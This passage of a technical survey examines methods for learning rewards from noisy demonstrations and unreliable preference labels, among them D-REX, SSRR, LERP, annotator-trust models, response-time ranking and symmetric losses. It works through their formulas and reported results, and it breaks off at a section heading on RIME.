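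The constant reward also beat the best demonstration on Beam Rider, Breakout and Q*bert, so part of D-REX's success on those games may come from rewarding survival. Survival cannot explain its result on Seaquest, where an agent can last indefinitely by doing nothing. The lack of a comparison with the constant reward on Hopper matters more, because a Hopper run ends when the robot falls.

On Atari, noise alone did not produce good enough rankings. The learned reward function often gave a small bonus for staying alive, and the agent sometimes stayed at the start screen collecting it. Brown and colleagues fixed this by adding four idle runs at the bottom of the ranking. This fix relies on the designer's knowledge that idleness is bad in most games.

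### The spacing between noise levels

Chen, Paleja and Gombolay (2020), in *Learning from Suboptimal Demonstration via Self-Supervised Reward Regression*, objected that D-REX uses the order of the noise levels but ignores the distances between them. Consider three rollouts with low, middle and high noise and predicted returns $r_1$, $r_2$ and $r_3$. Hold $r_1$ and $r_3$ fixed. The label "low beats middle" pushes $r_2$ down with strength $1-\sigma(r_1-r_2)$, and "middle beats high" pushes it up with strength $1-\sigma(r_2-r_3)$. These balance when

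$$r_1-r_2=r_2-r_3,\qquad\text{so}\qquad r_2=\frac{r_1+r_3}{2}.$$

The noise levels do not appear in the result. If the predicted returns are 3,000 at no noise and 0 at full noise, minimizing the loss gives the middle rollout a predicted return of 1,500, whether its noise level is 1% or 50%.

The 1% case exaggerates the problem. The proof assumes each return can be set independently, but a reward network computes returns from states, and a rollout with 1% noise visits mostly the same states as one with none. D-REX's filter would also discard that pair. But the objection still applies to pairs of middle noise levels, such as 35% and 65%, which the filter keeps.

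To see what the real relationship looks like, Chen and colleagues added noise to fully trained policies on five Atari games and five simulated robot tasks. An S-shaped curve described the results well:

$$S(\eta)=\frac{c}{1+e^{-k(\eta-x_0)}}+y_0.$$

The average $R^2$ (the share of variation explained) was 0.996, against 0.812 under D-REX's assumption. The Atari fits are weak evidence because a curve with four adjustable parameters will almost always fit five noise levels closely. The robot tasks were a better test because they had 20 levels. In practice, though, noise is added to a policy that imitates a poor demonstrator, and that policy's curve may differ from a fully trained policy's.

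### SSRR: fitting the curve first

SSRR (self-supervised reward regression) has to estimate the curve without seeing any true returns:

1. Run AIRL on the demonstrations to get a provisional policy and a provisional reward.
2. Add noise to the policy and score each rollout with the provisional reward.
3. Fit the S-shaped curve to these scores.
4. Train a new reward $\hat r$ so that its sum along each rollout matches the curve, by minimising $\mathbb{E}\big[(\sum_t \hat r(s_t,a_t)-S(\eta))^2\big]$.
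5. Train a policy on the new reward with SAC (soft actor-critic), another standard reinforcement learning algorithm.

The curve smooths out errors in individual scores, but it cannot correct an error in AIRL's reward that shifts the scores across a range of noise levels. Training on segments adds another approximation. If the curve assigns a return of 2,700 to a 1,000-step rollout, every 100-step segment of it gets a target of 270, whether Hopper was hopping or falling.

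AIRL's training does not include these noisy rollouts, so its reward may be inaccurate for them. Chen and colleagues therefore introduced Noisy-AIRL, which adds between 5% and 25% noise to half of the rollouts during AIRL's training. To correct for the noise's effect on which actions are chosen, it multiplies each action's term in the discriminator's loss by $\pi(a\mid s)/\pi_\eta(a\mid s)$, the action's probability without noise divided by its probability with noise.

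The next table shows how closely the learned rewards correlated with the true reward for each policy that generated the noisy rollouts. D-REX normally uses the clone, and SSRR uses Noisy-AIRL.

| Robot | Source of rollouts | SSRR | D-REX |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | Clone | 0.883 | 0.845 |
| HalfCheetah | AIRL | 0.917 | 0.895 |
| HalfCheetah | Noisy-AIRL | 0.941 | 0.860 |
| Hopper | Clone | −0.050 | −0.023 |
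| Hopper | AIRL | 0.813 | 0.797 |
| Hopper | Noisy-AIRL | 0.940 | 0.880 |
| Ant | Clone | 0.649 | 0.621 |
| Ant | AIRL | 0.615 | 0.335 |
| Ant | Noisy-AIRL | 0.970 | 0.199 |

On Hopper, the source of the rollouts mattered far more than the choice of loss. D-REX and SSRR both failed with rollouts from a cloned policy and did well with rollouts from Noisy-AIRL. The paper's introduction reports 0.797 for D-REX on Hopper, but that figure comes from AIRL rollouts. The strongest evidence for the fitted curve is from Ant, where Noisy-AIRL rollouts gave SSRR its best result and D-REX its worst.

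D-REX failed on Hopper with cloned rollouts, although it had succeeded in 2019. One possible reason is that Chen and colleagues stopped runs from ending early on Hopper and Ant. They note that when runs can end early, the true return is almost proportional to the length of the run, so any positive constant reward would correlate with it nearly perfectly.

For the final policies, they picked the best of five learned rewards by correlation with the true one. They report one return per method rather than one per source of rollouts:

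| Robot | Best demonstration | SSRR | D-REX |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 1,085 | 2,853 | 1,619 |
| Hopper | 1,253 | 3,298 | 1,574 |
| Ant | 1,202 | 3,944 | 2,185 |

They also taught a real robot arm a topspin stroke in table tennis from five deliberately mediocre demonstrations. When the learned stroke succeeded, it returned the ball 32% faster on average. It succeeded 75% of the time, compared with 20% for AIRL.

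### LERP: an expected gap for each pair

Huo and colleagues went back to pairwise labels in 2023 and built the spacing into the loss. Their method, LERP, divides the difference in predicted return by a number that depends on the two noise levels:

$$-\ln\sigma\!\left(\frac{\hat R(\tau_{\text{low}})-\hat R(\tau_{\text{high}})}{s}\right),\qquad s=\sqrt{\ln\eta_{\text{high}}-\ln\eta_{\text{low}}}.$$

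(The published formula swaps the two trajectories, which would reward the noisier one. This looks like a slip.)

The divisor comes from the Gumbel account of mistakes. Huo and colleagues derive an upper bound on the difference in value between two levels of noise in the demonstrator's *perceived rewards*, then apply it to random *actions* as if the two kinds of noise were equivalent. They aren't quite, because a demonstrator who misjudges rewards still makes mistakes that lose a lot of value less often than mistakes that lose little, while uniformly random actions are chosen without regard to value.

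The gradient of the loss with respect to the difference in predicted return, $d$, has magnitude $\frac1s\big(1-\sigma(d/s)\big)$. At the start of training, $d$ is about zero, so the magnitude is about $1/(2s)$. In D-REX, it would be about 0.5 for every pair.

| Noise levels | $s$ | Pull at the start | Gap needed for 88% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% and 95% | 1.72 | 0.29 | 3.43 |
| 5% and 10% | 0.83 | 0.60 | 1.67 |
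| 50% and 55% | 0.31 | 1.62 | 0.62 |
| 90% and 95% | 0.23 | 2.15 | 0.47 |

A pair at 50% and 55% initially has more than five times the influence of a pair at 5% and 95%, but needs a much smaller gap in return to satisfy the loss. The divisor therefore encodes how large a gap in return to expect, not how far to trust the label. Labels on closely spaced pairs are the least trustworthy because the runs overlap most, so D-REX discards those pairs. LERP amplifies the error when such a label is wrong.

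The expected gaps also can't all be exact, because no set of returns could match every one. The formula gives a gap of 0.83 from 10% to 20% noise and the same gap from 20% to 40%. The gap from 10% to 40% should then be 1.67, but the formula gives 1.18. These values are still consistent as upper bounds.

Zero noise causes a separate problem, because $\ln 0$ is undefined. As $\eta_{\text{low}}$ approaches zero, $s$ grows without limit and the pull vanishes, so comparisons with the noise-free clone would have no effect on the model. The 20 noise levels in the robot experiments include 0.00, and the published paper does not explain how the calculation handles it. Replacing zero with a small number would work, but the choice of number would determine how much these comparisons count. The Atari experiments avoid the problem by starting at 5% noise.

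#### What the weighting changed

Huo and colleagues report mean returns over nine trials:

| Robot | Clone | GAIL | D-REX | LERP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 393 | −12 | 908 | 1,107 |
| Hopper | 973 | 1,086 | 1,541 | 2,809 |
| Ant | 697 | 739 | 395 | 613 |
| Walker2d | 233 | 296 | 1,494 | 1,826 |
| Humanoid | 201 | 161 | 437 | 634 |

LERP beat D-REX on all five robots and on six of seven Atari games, but on Ant both scored below the behavior-cloned policy they started from. Huo and colleagues name SSRR as a competitor but give no figures for it in their table of returns. GAIL's return on Hopper is 1,086 in that table but 2,700 in the D-REX paper, so returns from different papers are hard to compare.

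The paper also reports how often each reward model correctly ordered unseen pairs of trajectories. On the one-sixth of pairs with the most similar noise levels, LERP was right 82.0% of the time and D-REX 76.3%. On all pairs, the figures were 92.7% and 89.9%. LERP's gain is larger on similar pairs, as the weighting should produce. But the paper does not specify whether the "correct" order comes from the true returns or from the noise levels. If it comes from the noise levels, the test measures agreement with the automatic labels, not whether those labels are right.

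The evidence for giving close pairs extra weight is mixed. A variant called LERP-L instead multiplies the difference in return by $|\eta_i-\eta_j|$, so close pairs count less. On the original demonstrations, LERP-L's reward correlated better with the true return than LERP's on three of five robots. On unseen trajectories from a stronger policy, LERP did better on four of five, with the largest gain on Humanoid (0.964 against 0.608), but worse on Walker2d (−0.122 against 0.421).

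Hopper's results are harder to explain. LERP's correlation was 0.990 on the noisy rollouts but −0.624 on the unseen, better trajectories, where its reward tended to be higher for the worse runs. D-REX's correlation there was even lower, at −0.909. The policy trained on LERP's reward still scored 2,809.

### When noise is a poor guide

A reward model can learn the wrong reward even when the noise ranking is correct. Suppose the demonstrator always makes Hopper lean back in mid-air, which slows it down slightly. The clone leans back too, and random torques disturb the lean. Hopper falls more often in the noisier runs, so it is correct to rank them lower. But leaning back is also most common in the highest-ranked runs, so the reward model can learn to reward it. More runs of the clone would strengthen this association. Random actions show which parts of the demonstrator's behaviour are fragile,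 but they cannot separate the useful parts from consistent bad habits.

The labels can also be wrong, because a little noise sometimes improves a clone's behaviour. Brown and colleagues found that clones without noise often got stuck in Atari games. In Breakout, for example, a clone might never release a new ball after losing one, and a little randomness gets the game going again. They therefore used 2% rather than zero as their lowest noise level on Atari.

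*PROF* (2025) uses noisy copies of expert trajectories to choose between candidate reward functions. It leaves the last transition of each copy unchanged because a single step decides the outcome in some tasks, and noise in that transition could turn a failure into a success or the reverse.

Pan and colleagues warned in 2026 that performance may not fall steadily with noise in more complex domains, but they did not test this. Crowley, Serlin and colleagues had already tried noise rankings on a more complex task in *SPLASH!* (2025), a capture-the-flag game between two teams of two simulated boats. The first obstacle was cloning a policy that won often enough for noise to make it worse. A clone of the low-level steering commands won only 2 of 100 games against a scripted opponent, and adding noise to a policy that loses nearly every game leaves little to rank. A clone that chose between prepared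 manoeuvres such as "attack" and "guard" won 99.

Comparing segments caused another problem for D-REX. On Atari, it keeps T-REX's rule about which segment may start earlier. If both games are lost, D-REX can then rank the final moments of one above the opening of the other, where nothing has gone wrong yet. Crowley and colleagues compared whole games instead, and discarded any pair in which the less noisy game had the lower score or the worse result. They also required the reward to end above its starting value in a win and below it in a loss. The resulting reward followed the score through a game, while D-REX's did not clearly show who was winning.

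These corrections require a score, which demonstrations alone do not provide. Crowley and colleagues did not train a policy on the learned reward. The real boats they raced on the Charles River used the cloned policy, which won one game, lost one and drew one.

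## How can a model represent the reliability of each preference?

The losses in T-REX and D-REX include no estimate of label reliability, whether the labels come from a careful annotator, an inattentive one or a noise schedule. A reward model can include such an estimate as a single number for the whole dataset or, in more complex versions, as a number for each annotator or each label.

### One reliability for all labels

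The noisy-rational model uses $\beta$ as the shared number and gives the label probability $\sigma(\beta d)$, where $d$ is again the predicted gap in favour of the label. *A Generalized Acquisition Function for Preference-based Reward Learning* (2024) simulates annotators this way, tuning $\beta$ so that about 95% of their answers agree with the true reward. Error rates still vary widely between pairs. At $\beta=1$ and with returns in thousands, annotators misjudge Hopper runs A and B 27% of the time and runs A and C 4.7% of the time. With a gap of 10, they would make a mistake about once in 22,000 comparisons.

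People are not that accurate, because they also misclick on easy pairs. Christiano and colleagues mixed in random answers for this reason: the chance of a human error does not fall to zero as the gap grows. Written with a flip rate $\varepsilon$, the probability of a label becomes

$$P=(1-\varepsilon)\,\sigma(d)+\varepsilon\,\sigma(-d)=\varepsilon+(1-2\varepsilon)\,\sigma(d).$$

With a flip rate of $\varepsilon$, the model gives every label a probability of at least $\varepsilon$, so the loss on a single label cannot exceed $-\ln\varepsilon$. This cap is 3.0 at a flip rate of 5% and 1.6 at 20%. Without a flip rate, a label that contradicts a predicted gap of 10 has a loss of 10.

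A constant error rate alone would understate the errors on close pairs. *Noisy Pairwise-Comparison Random Search for Smooth Nonconvex Optimization* (El Bakkali El Kadi, Bouftini and colleagues, 2026) proves guarantees for a search algorithm that uses only comparisons. If every comparison beats chance by a fixed margin, halving the target error (the size of the remaining gradient) takes four times as many comparisons. If reliability shrinks with the gap between the options, it takes sixteen times as many. (The paper's formulas divide by $\beta$ instead of multiplying, so a larger $\beta$ there means a less reliable annotator.) The formula above combines both kinds of error.

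#### Which labels were probably flipped?

Suppose the flip rate is 20% and the reward model scores A higher than C by 3, but the label ranks C higher. Either the annotator judged C better, which has probability 0.047, and the label was recorded correctly, or the annotator judged A better and the label was flipped. The first case has probability $0.047\times0.8=0.038$ and the second $0.953\times0.2=0.191$, so the probability that the label was flipped is $0.191/(0.038+0.191)\approx0.83$. For a label that contradicts a gap of 1, the same calculation gives about 0.40.

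Call this probability $q$. Differentiating the loss shows that the label pulls the gap $d$ upwards with strength

$$(1-q)-\sigma(d),$$

where the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss has $1-\sigma(d)$. Training therefore treats each label as a vote of weight $1-q$ for the recorded order and weight $q$ for the opposite order.

| Predicted gap in favour of the label | Probability of a flip | Pull, no flip rate | Pull, 20% flip rate |
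|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1% | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| 1 | 8% | 0.27 | 0.18 |
| −1 | 40% | 0.73 | 0.33 |
| −3 | 83% | 0.95 | 0.12 |

The labels that most strongly contradict the reward model lose most of their influence. This helps if the model is roughly right, but early in training it may not be, and then correct labels lose influence instead.

The fitted rewards also depend on the assumed flip rate $\varepsilon$. If 20% of labels are flipped but $\varepsilon$ is set to zero, 77% of labels on A and C put A first, and the fitted gap shrinks from 3 to 1.2. If $\varepsilon$ is set to 20% when no labels are flipped, the model can predict at most 80% agreement on any pair, but 95% of the labels on A and C agree. The fitted gap then grows without limit unless something else restrains it. A designer can estimate $\varepsilon$ from the disagreement that remains on the clearest pairs, but has to assume that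 it is below one half, because a flip rate of 80% with the reward's sign reversed predicts the same labels as a rate of 20%.

### Why labels cannot each have their own β

It's tempting to go further and let training find a separate $\beta_i\ge0$ for every label, so that bad labels end up with low values. With one label per pair, this fails. The loss on label $i$ is

$$\ln\!\big(1+e^{-\beta_i d_i}\big).$$

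If the reward agrees with the label, $d_i$ is positive and the loss falls towards zero as $\beta_i$ grows, so the best $\beta_i$ is infinite. If the reward contradicts the label, $d_i$ is negative and any positive $\beta_i$ raises the loss above $\ln 2$, so the best $\beta_i$ is zero. The fitted coefficients therefore depend only on whether each label agrees with the reward. The smallest possible total loss is $\ln 2$ times the number of labels the reward contradicts, so it doesn't depend on the size of any gap.

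In the earlier example with three labels on Hopper runs, reversing the label on A and B leaves the labels consistent, so all three, including the wrong one, get infinite reliability. Reversing the label on A and C instead creates a cycle. The orders A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B each contradict one label and have the same loss, so which label gets $\beta_i=0$ is arbitrary. Gradient training can also make an early mistake permanent, because a label with $\beta_i=0$ no longer affects the reward.

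Allowing negative coefficients makes the problem worse, because each $\beta_i$ can then take the sign of $d_i$ and grow, bringing the loss as close to zero as we like. Any reward that gives the two trajectories in each pair different returns can do this well, including the negative of the true reward.

Many labels per pair would not be enough either, because they determine only the product $\beta_i d_i$, and $\beta_i$ could differ between pairs.

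#### Adding bounds and a penalty

Hong, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Preference Scaling for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, do fit one number per pair, but restrict it. Their scale $\tau$ divides the gap and must stay between two bounds chosen in advance. The loss is

$$\tau\ln\!\big(1+e^{-d/\tau}\big)+\rho\,\tau,$$

where $\rho$ is a constant above $-\ln2$. They prove that if a fraction $p$ of annotators prefers one trajectory, the best $\tau$ is always at one of the bounds, and the fitted gap is $\tau\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$. Which bound applies depends on whether the entropy of $p$ is above or below $-\rho$.

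With $\rho=-0.5$ and bounds of 0.1 and 5, the values Hong and colleagues use in an illustration, the switch comes at about 80% agreement. A pair with 75% agreement gets a gap of 0.11, and one with 85% agreement gets 8.7. The designer's bounds thus largely determine the sizes of the gaps.

With one label per pair, the best $\tau$ depends on the size of the predicted gap, not on whether the label agrees with the reward. Between the bounds, it is about $|d|/1.39$, so a contradicting label pulls with strength 0.8 and an agreeing one with 0.2, however large the gap. The method can represent clear and ambiguous preferences, and Hong and colleagues report better policies with it, but it doesn't give wrong labels less influence than correct ones.

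### Trust in each annotator

If the data record who gave each label, a model can use one coefficient per annotator, and thousands of labels may then share a handful of coefficients. (The same idea can give each kind of feedback its own coefficient.) Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues (2026), in *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip*, do this in a method called TriTrust-PBRL. The probability that annotator $k$ prefers trajectory $i$ to trajectory $j$ is

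$$\sigma\big(\alpha_k(\hat R(\tau_i)-\hat R(\tau_j))\big),$$

and training fits the trust parameters $\alpha_k$ together with the reward. A positive $\alpha_k$ means trust, a value near zero means that the annotator's labels hardly count, and a negative value reverses them.

Near $\alpha_k=0$, each label changes the trust $\alpha_k$ in proportion to $(q_k-\tfrac12)\,|d|$ on average, where $q_k$ is how often the annotator agrees with the current reward. Trust therefore rises when agreement is 90%, stays the same at 50%, and falls at 10% as fast as it rises at 90%. An annotator who is wrong 90% of the time provides as much information as one who is right 90% of the time, once the model has learned to reverse the labels.

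Hosseini and colleagues needed three adjustments to make training stable. They limit each annotator's trust parameter to between −1 and 1 with a tanh function, because otherwise the parameters grew until the gradients vanished. They divide the parameters by the largest magnitude among them, so that at least one annotator always has full trust or full distrust. They also weight each annotator's loss by the magnitude of the trust parameter, so that random labels have less influence on the reward model.

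#### Who counts as reliable?

As with $\beta$ earlier, reversing the sign of the reward and of every trust parameter leaves the predictions unchanged. Three reliable annotators and one who reverses everything therefore look the same as one reliable annotator and three who reverse everything, under the opposite reward. Hosseini and colleagues prove that, apart from scaling, the only ambiguities are this sign and an added constant, if comparisons link all the trajectories together and annotators are linked by pairs that they have both labelled.

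Shared pairs matter because they allow one annotator's labels to be checked against another's. Suppose one annotator compares only A with B and another compares only B with C. If the second says that B is better than C, B may really be better, or the annotator may be reversing the truth, and we can't tell which from the first annotator's labels.

The experiments break the second condition, since every simulated annotator labelled different pairs. The method still worked, probably because one reward network scores similar segments from all the annotators, which links the annotators indirectly. As for the sign, all trust parameters start at 0.01, which the scaling turns into 1. Training therefore starts by treating all annotators as equally reliable, and the reward follows the majority. Hosseini and colleagues state that the method needs most annotators to be reliable.

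#### Results with simulated annotators

Each main test used four simulated annotators and 10 random seeds. Three annotators gave labels that matched the true reward, and the fourth either reversed every preference or answered at random. The comparison methods were PEBBLE, which trusts all labels equally, RIME, which discards or flips suspect labels, and MCP, which blends labelled pairs together to dilute errors. Hosseini and colleagues give the results as learning curves:

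- With a reversing annotator, TriTrust-PBRL came close to a policy trained on the true reward in a task where a robot arm sweeps an object into a target area. PEBBLE failed to learn the task, and RIME and MCP fell in between.
- On Cheetah-Run, a running task, TriTrust-PBRL again did best with a reversing annotator but stayed below the policy trained on the true reward. The trust parameters had not finished converging.
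- With a random annotator, the advantage was small. RIME kept pace for much of training on the sweeping task, and all the methods did about equally well on Cheetah-Run.

So the clearest gains come from recovering the true preferences behind reversed labels, which is impossible with random labels. But an annotator who consistently prefers the worse behaviour is probably rarer than a careless one.

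Another test on Walker-Walk varied the mix of five annotators and the number of comparisons, from 500 to 10,000. Two reliable annotators and three random ones gave moderate results with up to 1,000 comparisons and high returns with 10,000. When reversing annotators dominated, more data did not help. Some mixtures improved at 5,000 comparisons, then got worse at 10,000, perhaps because an early error in the reward led the robot to collect the wrong data.

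Hosseini and colleagues acknowledge that a single trust value per annotator can't represent someone who judges clear falls well but subtle differences in gait badly. It also can't detect shared errors, such as those caused by a bad camera angle, because annotators who make the same mistake agree with one another and all receive high trust values.

### Response time and strength of preference

Errors are most common when the gap is small, so any sign that a choice was close is also evidence that the label may be wrong. A slow response is one such sign, because people tend to answer faster when their preference is strong. However, response times are hard to compare because some people are faster than others and some clips take longer to judge.

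Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025), in *ResponseRank*, avoid converting seconds into strength. Their method only ranks comparisons within a group where the times are comparable, such as those from one annotator:

1. Sort the group's comparisons from fastest to slowest.
2. Add an imaginary comparison with a gap of zero at the end.
3. Train the reward model to reproduce this order with the Plackett–Luce model, which extends Bradley–Terry to longer rankings by choosing the top item, then the next, and so on.

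For two comparisons with predicted gaps $d_1$ (fast) and $d_2$ (slow), the probability of the ranking is

$$\frac{e^{d_1}}{e^{d_1}+e^{d_2}+1}\cdot\frac{e^{d_2}}{e^{d_2}+1}.$$

The last factor is the Bradley–Terry probability for the slow comparison. Predicted gaps of 2 for the fast answer and 1 for the slow one give a loss of 0.72, and swapping the gaps raises it to 1.53. The Bradley–Terry loss is 0.44 in both cases because it does not use response times. For a group with a single comparison, the loss is exactly the Bradley–Terry loss, so labels without a recorded time can stay in the dataset.

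The ranking also changes how much each label affects training. At the start, when both reward gaps are zero, the loss gradient with respect to the gap has magnitude 0.67 for the fast answer and 0.17 for the slow one. Bradley–Terry would give both 0.5. A careless click is also fast, so it initially has four times the influence of a slow, considered answer.

#### Synthetic data

Kaufmann and colleagues first used artificial items with known values. Each dataset had 50 training comparisons in five groups, each with its own random speed. They generated the answers in three ways, the last of which was drift diffusion, a psychological model in which evidence builds up until it reaches a threshold, producing both the choice and the response time. The table gives accuracy on new pairs, averaged over 100 datasets.

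| How the answers arise | Bradley–Terry | ResponseRank | ResponseRank, times shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|
| No errors | 77.7% | 82.1% | 69.0% |
| Noisy-rational | 76.9% | 80.8% | 67.3% |
| Drift diffusion | 76.3% | 77.7% | 67.2% |

ResponseRank matched Bradley–Terry with 61% to 83% of the data. On the noisy-rational data, the correlation between true and predicted gap sizes rose from 0.53 to 0.68. The grouping was essential, because ranking all the comparisons together despite the different speeds gave 71.0% on those data, worse than ignoring the times.

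#### Real annotators

For the test with human labels, Kaufmann and colleagues used MultiPref, a dataset of preferences between texts written by language models, with four annotations for each comparison. They trained reward models on one annotation per comparison and tried several ways of ranking the comparisons by strength. They scored the models on RewardBench 2, a separate benchmark, and averaged the scores over 30 runs.

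| Ranking based on | Score |
|---|---|
| Nothing (Bradley–Terry) | 52.6% |
| Random order | 47.7% |
| Response time | 47.2% |
| Stated strength ("slight" or "clear") | 53.2% |
| Agreement among the four annotators | 55.6% |

Response time did no better than a random order. The recorded time included time spent writing justifications and answering other questions, and it correlated far more with text length (0.47) than with agreement (−0.08). The gain of 0.6 points from stated preference strength was not statistically significant (p = 0.41). Agreement worked, but it requires four annotations per comparison, which cost more than the single label Bradley–Terry uses. The agreement scores also have to be fairly accurate, because the result fell below Bradley–Terry once half of them were shuffled.

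#### Robot control

In the robot experiments, Kaufmann and colleagues ranked 4,000 training comparisons by the true difference in return. Real annotators could not rank them this precisely. The table gives mean final returns over five runs, with 95% confidence intervals.

| Robot | Bradley–Terry | ResponseRank |
|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 5,084 ± 862 | 5,345 ± 433 |
| Swimmer | 21 ± 33 | 168 ± 202 |
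| Walker2d | 2,532 ± 792 | 2,364 ± 1,643 |

The intervals overlap for all three robots. With heavy noise added to the rewards behind the labels, ResponseRank fell further behind on Walker2d, at 1,637 against 2,392. These results provide little evidence that knowing the strength of preferences improves a robot's policy, even when the strength is exact.

### Stated confidence as a soft label

Annotators can also say how sure they are. Christiano and colleagues used a limited form of this. When a person marked two clips as equally good, they recorded half a vote for each, and they dropped pairs that the person could not compare. *Weak Human Preference Supervision For Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) objected that this leaves out "at least as good as", a judgement people often make in practice.

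A soft label generalises the half vote to any number $\mu$ between 0 and 1:

$$-\mu\ln\sigma(d)-(1-\mu)\ln\sigma(-d).$$

This loss is lowest when $\sigma(d)=\mu$, so a soft label sets a target for the gap. A label of 0.8 sets the target at about 1.39, and a label of 0.6 sets it at about 0.41.

Whether a soft label is appropriate depends on what the annotator means by "80% sure". If they mean that A is only somewhat better, a soft label of 0.8 is right. If they mean that A is clearly better but they might have mixed up the clips, that soft label would shrink a true reward gap of 3 to 1.39, and it would be better to model the preference as having a 20% chance of being flipped. The two approaches have the same gradient when the soft label $\mu$ equals $1-q$, where $q$ is the estimated probability that the preference was flipped. However, $q$ changes as the reward model improves, while a soft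 label stays fixed.

On MultiPref, Kaufmann and colleagues turned the agreement scores into soft labels and gained 0.5 points over ordinary labels, which was not significant (p = 0.31). Using the same scores to rank comparisons had gained 3.0 points. Ranking may have worked better because it needs only the order of the scores to be right, whereas soft labels use each score as an exact probability.

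### Predicted variance

Another option is for the reward model to predict its own uncertainty. The classic way to use such a prediction comes from Thurstone's model of comparison. Suppose the perceived return of each trajectory is normally distributed, with mean $M$ and variance $V$, and the two are independent. Then

$$P(i\succ j)=\Phi\!\left(\frac{M_i-M_j}{\sqrt{V_i+V_j}}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. More variance in either trajectory moves the probability towards 50%, so a surprising label about an uncertain pair does less to change the means.

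Lin and Shin (2025), in *Uncertainty-Aware Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Suboptimal Demonstrations*, a preprint from December 2025, aim for the same effect with a method called GR-IRL. A network predicts a mean and a variance for the reward of every state-action pair. To get a probability, they replace each exponential in the Bradley–Terry formula with its average. The average of $e^X$ for a normal variable is $e^{M+V/2}$, so for two trajectories the formula becomes

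$$P(i\succ j)=\sigma\Big(M_i-M_j+\tfrac12(V_i-V_j)\Big),$$

with $M$ and $V$ summed over the trajectory. Variance now acts as a bonus to the trajectory's score. The table compares the two formulas for runs A and B, with means of 3 and 2.

| Variance of A | Variance of B | P(A preferred), Thurstone | P(A preferred), GR-IRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 76% | 73% |
| 4 | 4 | 64% | 73% |
| 5 | 1 | 66% | 95% |
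| 1 | 5 | 66% | 27% |

Raising both variances equally has no effect in GR-IRL. If only B becomes more uncertain, GR-IRL predicts that annotators will prefer B, even though B has the lower mean. This contradicts Lin and Shin's description, in which variance reduces confidence in ambiguous rankings. Training can also fit a label by raising the preferred trajectory's variance instead of its mean, which would not help the policy because the policy trains only on the mean.

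Lin and Shin trained their reward model on ranked segments, as T-REX does. GR-IRL ranked trajectories correctly more often than T-REX, with 99.88% versus 99.78% on Hopper, 98.42% versus 97.35% on Ant, and 98.67% versus 98.42% on HalfCheetah. GR-IRL's policies also earned higher returns in the published learning curves, though both methods struggled on HalfCheetah. A map of Hopper's states shows more variance where good and bad demonstrators overlap, but the formula does not convert that variance into lower confidence. Something else, such as the extra flexibility of a second output, therefore probably explains the better policies. A comparison with the Thurstone formula on the same data would help settle this.

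### Losses that do not need a reliability estimate

Nishimori, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences*, avoid estimating reliability by using a symmetric loss, as RIL-Co does, so that $\ell(d)+\ell(-d)$ equals a constant $K$. An example is the sigmoid loss, $\ell(d)=1/(1+e^{d})$, for which $K=1$. If a fraction $\varepsilon$ of labels is flipped at random, the average loss on a pair is

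$$(1-\varepsilon)\,\ell(d)+\varepsilon\,\ell(-d)=(1-2\varepsilon)\,\ell(d)+\varepsilon K.$$

When $\varepsilon$ is below one half, this average is a positive multiple of the loss on clean labels, plus a constant. The same reward therefore minimises both, and finding it doesn't require knowing $\varepsilon$. For the ordinary logistic loss, the average is instead $\ell(d)+\varepsilon d$. The extra term penalises large gaps in the correct direction, and the penalty grows with the flip rate.

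The result also applies to annotators who favour the clip on the left. If the clips' positions are random, this bias has the same effect on the average loss as randomly flipping labels, because swapping the two clips reverses which one they choose.

A reward learned with a symmetric loss does not recover how much better one option is than another. Nishimori and colleagues prove that, with unlimited data, the learned reward ranks options correctly, and that a correct ranking is enough for the new policy to beat the one it started from. They consider a single choice between options with fixed rewards. When outcomes are uncertain, a correct ranking may not be enough. Suppose a cautious gait always produces B, with a return of 2, and a fast gait produces A 60% of the time and C otherwise, for an average return of 1.8. A learned reward that gives A, B and C returns of 10, 2 and 0 ranks them correctly,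 but it raises the fast gait's average to 6, so the robot would choose the worse gait.

The main test of reward accuracy used pairs of handwritten digits, where the larger digit has the higher reward. Nishimori and colleagues drew labels for 10,000 training pairs from the Bradley–Terry model, then flipped some of the labels. The table gives accuracy on new pairs, averaged over five runs.

| Loss | Symmetric? | No flips | 20% flipped | 40% flipped |
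|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic | No | 89.8% | 73.9% | 58.3% |
| Unhinged ($1-d$) | Yes | 77.7% | 74.0% | 61.6% |
| Sigmoid | Yes | 91.2% | 85.6% | 68.8% |
| Ramp | Yes | 92.2% | 86.8% | 70.8% |

The unhinged loss is symmetric too but did poorly even on clean labels, so symmetry alone did not produce these gains. The sigmoid and ramp losses are also bounded, so a contradicting label has little or no pull once the predicted gap is large. At a gap of 3, a contradicting label has a pull of 0.05 under the sigmoid loss, compared with 0.95 under the logistic loss. A flip rate has a similar effect, but its value has to be chosen.

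They also fine-tuned a small language model on preferences without a separate reward model. On the UltraFeedback dataset with 40% of labels flipped, the model trained with the sigmoid loss won 60.7% of comparisons against reference answers, compared with 55.5% for the logistic loss and 55.2% for a corrected logistic loss that was given the true flip rate. Without added flips, the sigmoid loss still outperformed the logistic loss, 63.3% to 60.3%, so robustness to the added noise explains only part of its advantage.

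These experiments flipped labels at the same rate on easy and hard pairs, as the proof assumes. Nishimori and colleagues point out that real annotators make more mistakes when the options are similar, but leave that case to future work.

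## Can wrong preferences be found and removed during training?

A symmetric loss limits the harm from wrong labels but leaves them in the dataset. Other methods try to identify wrong labels while the reward model is training, then drop or reverse them. They rely mainly on the loss on each label.

Neural networks tend to fit patterns that many examples share before they memorise the exceptions. Suppose annotators chose the faster of two Hopper clips in 95 labels, and chose the slower one in the other five for reasons unrelated to anything in the clips. Raising the reward for speed lowers the loss on 95 labels at once, so the network learns to reward speed first. The five exceptions then have a high loss, which falls only if training continues long enough for the network to memorise them. Until then, a high loss suggests that a label is wrong.

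The loss separates wrong labels from correct ones well only when the clips differ a lot. If the predicted reward gap between two clips is 3, a correct label has a loss of 0.05 and a reversed one has a loss of 3.05. If the gap is 0.1, the losses are 0.64 and 0.74. The flip probability in the previous section uses the same information to reduce a label's influence gradually, while the two algorithms below make a firm decision about each label.

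### RIME: two thresholds and a warm start

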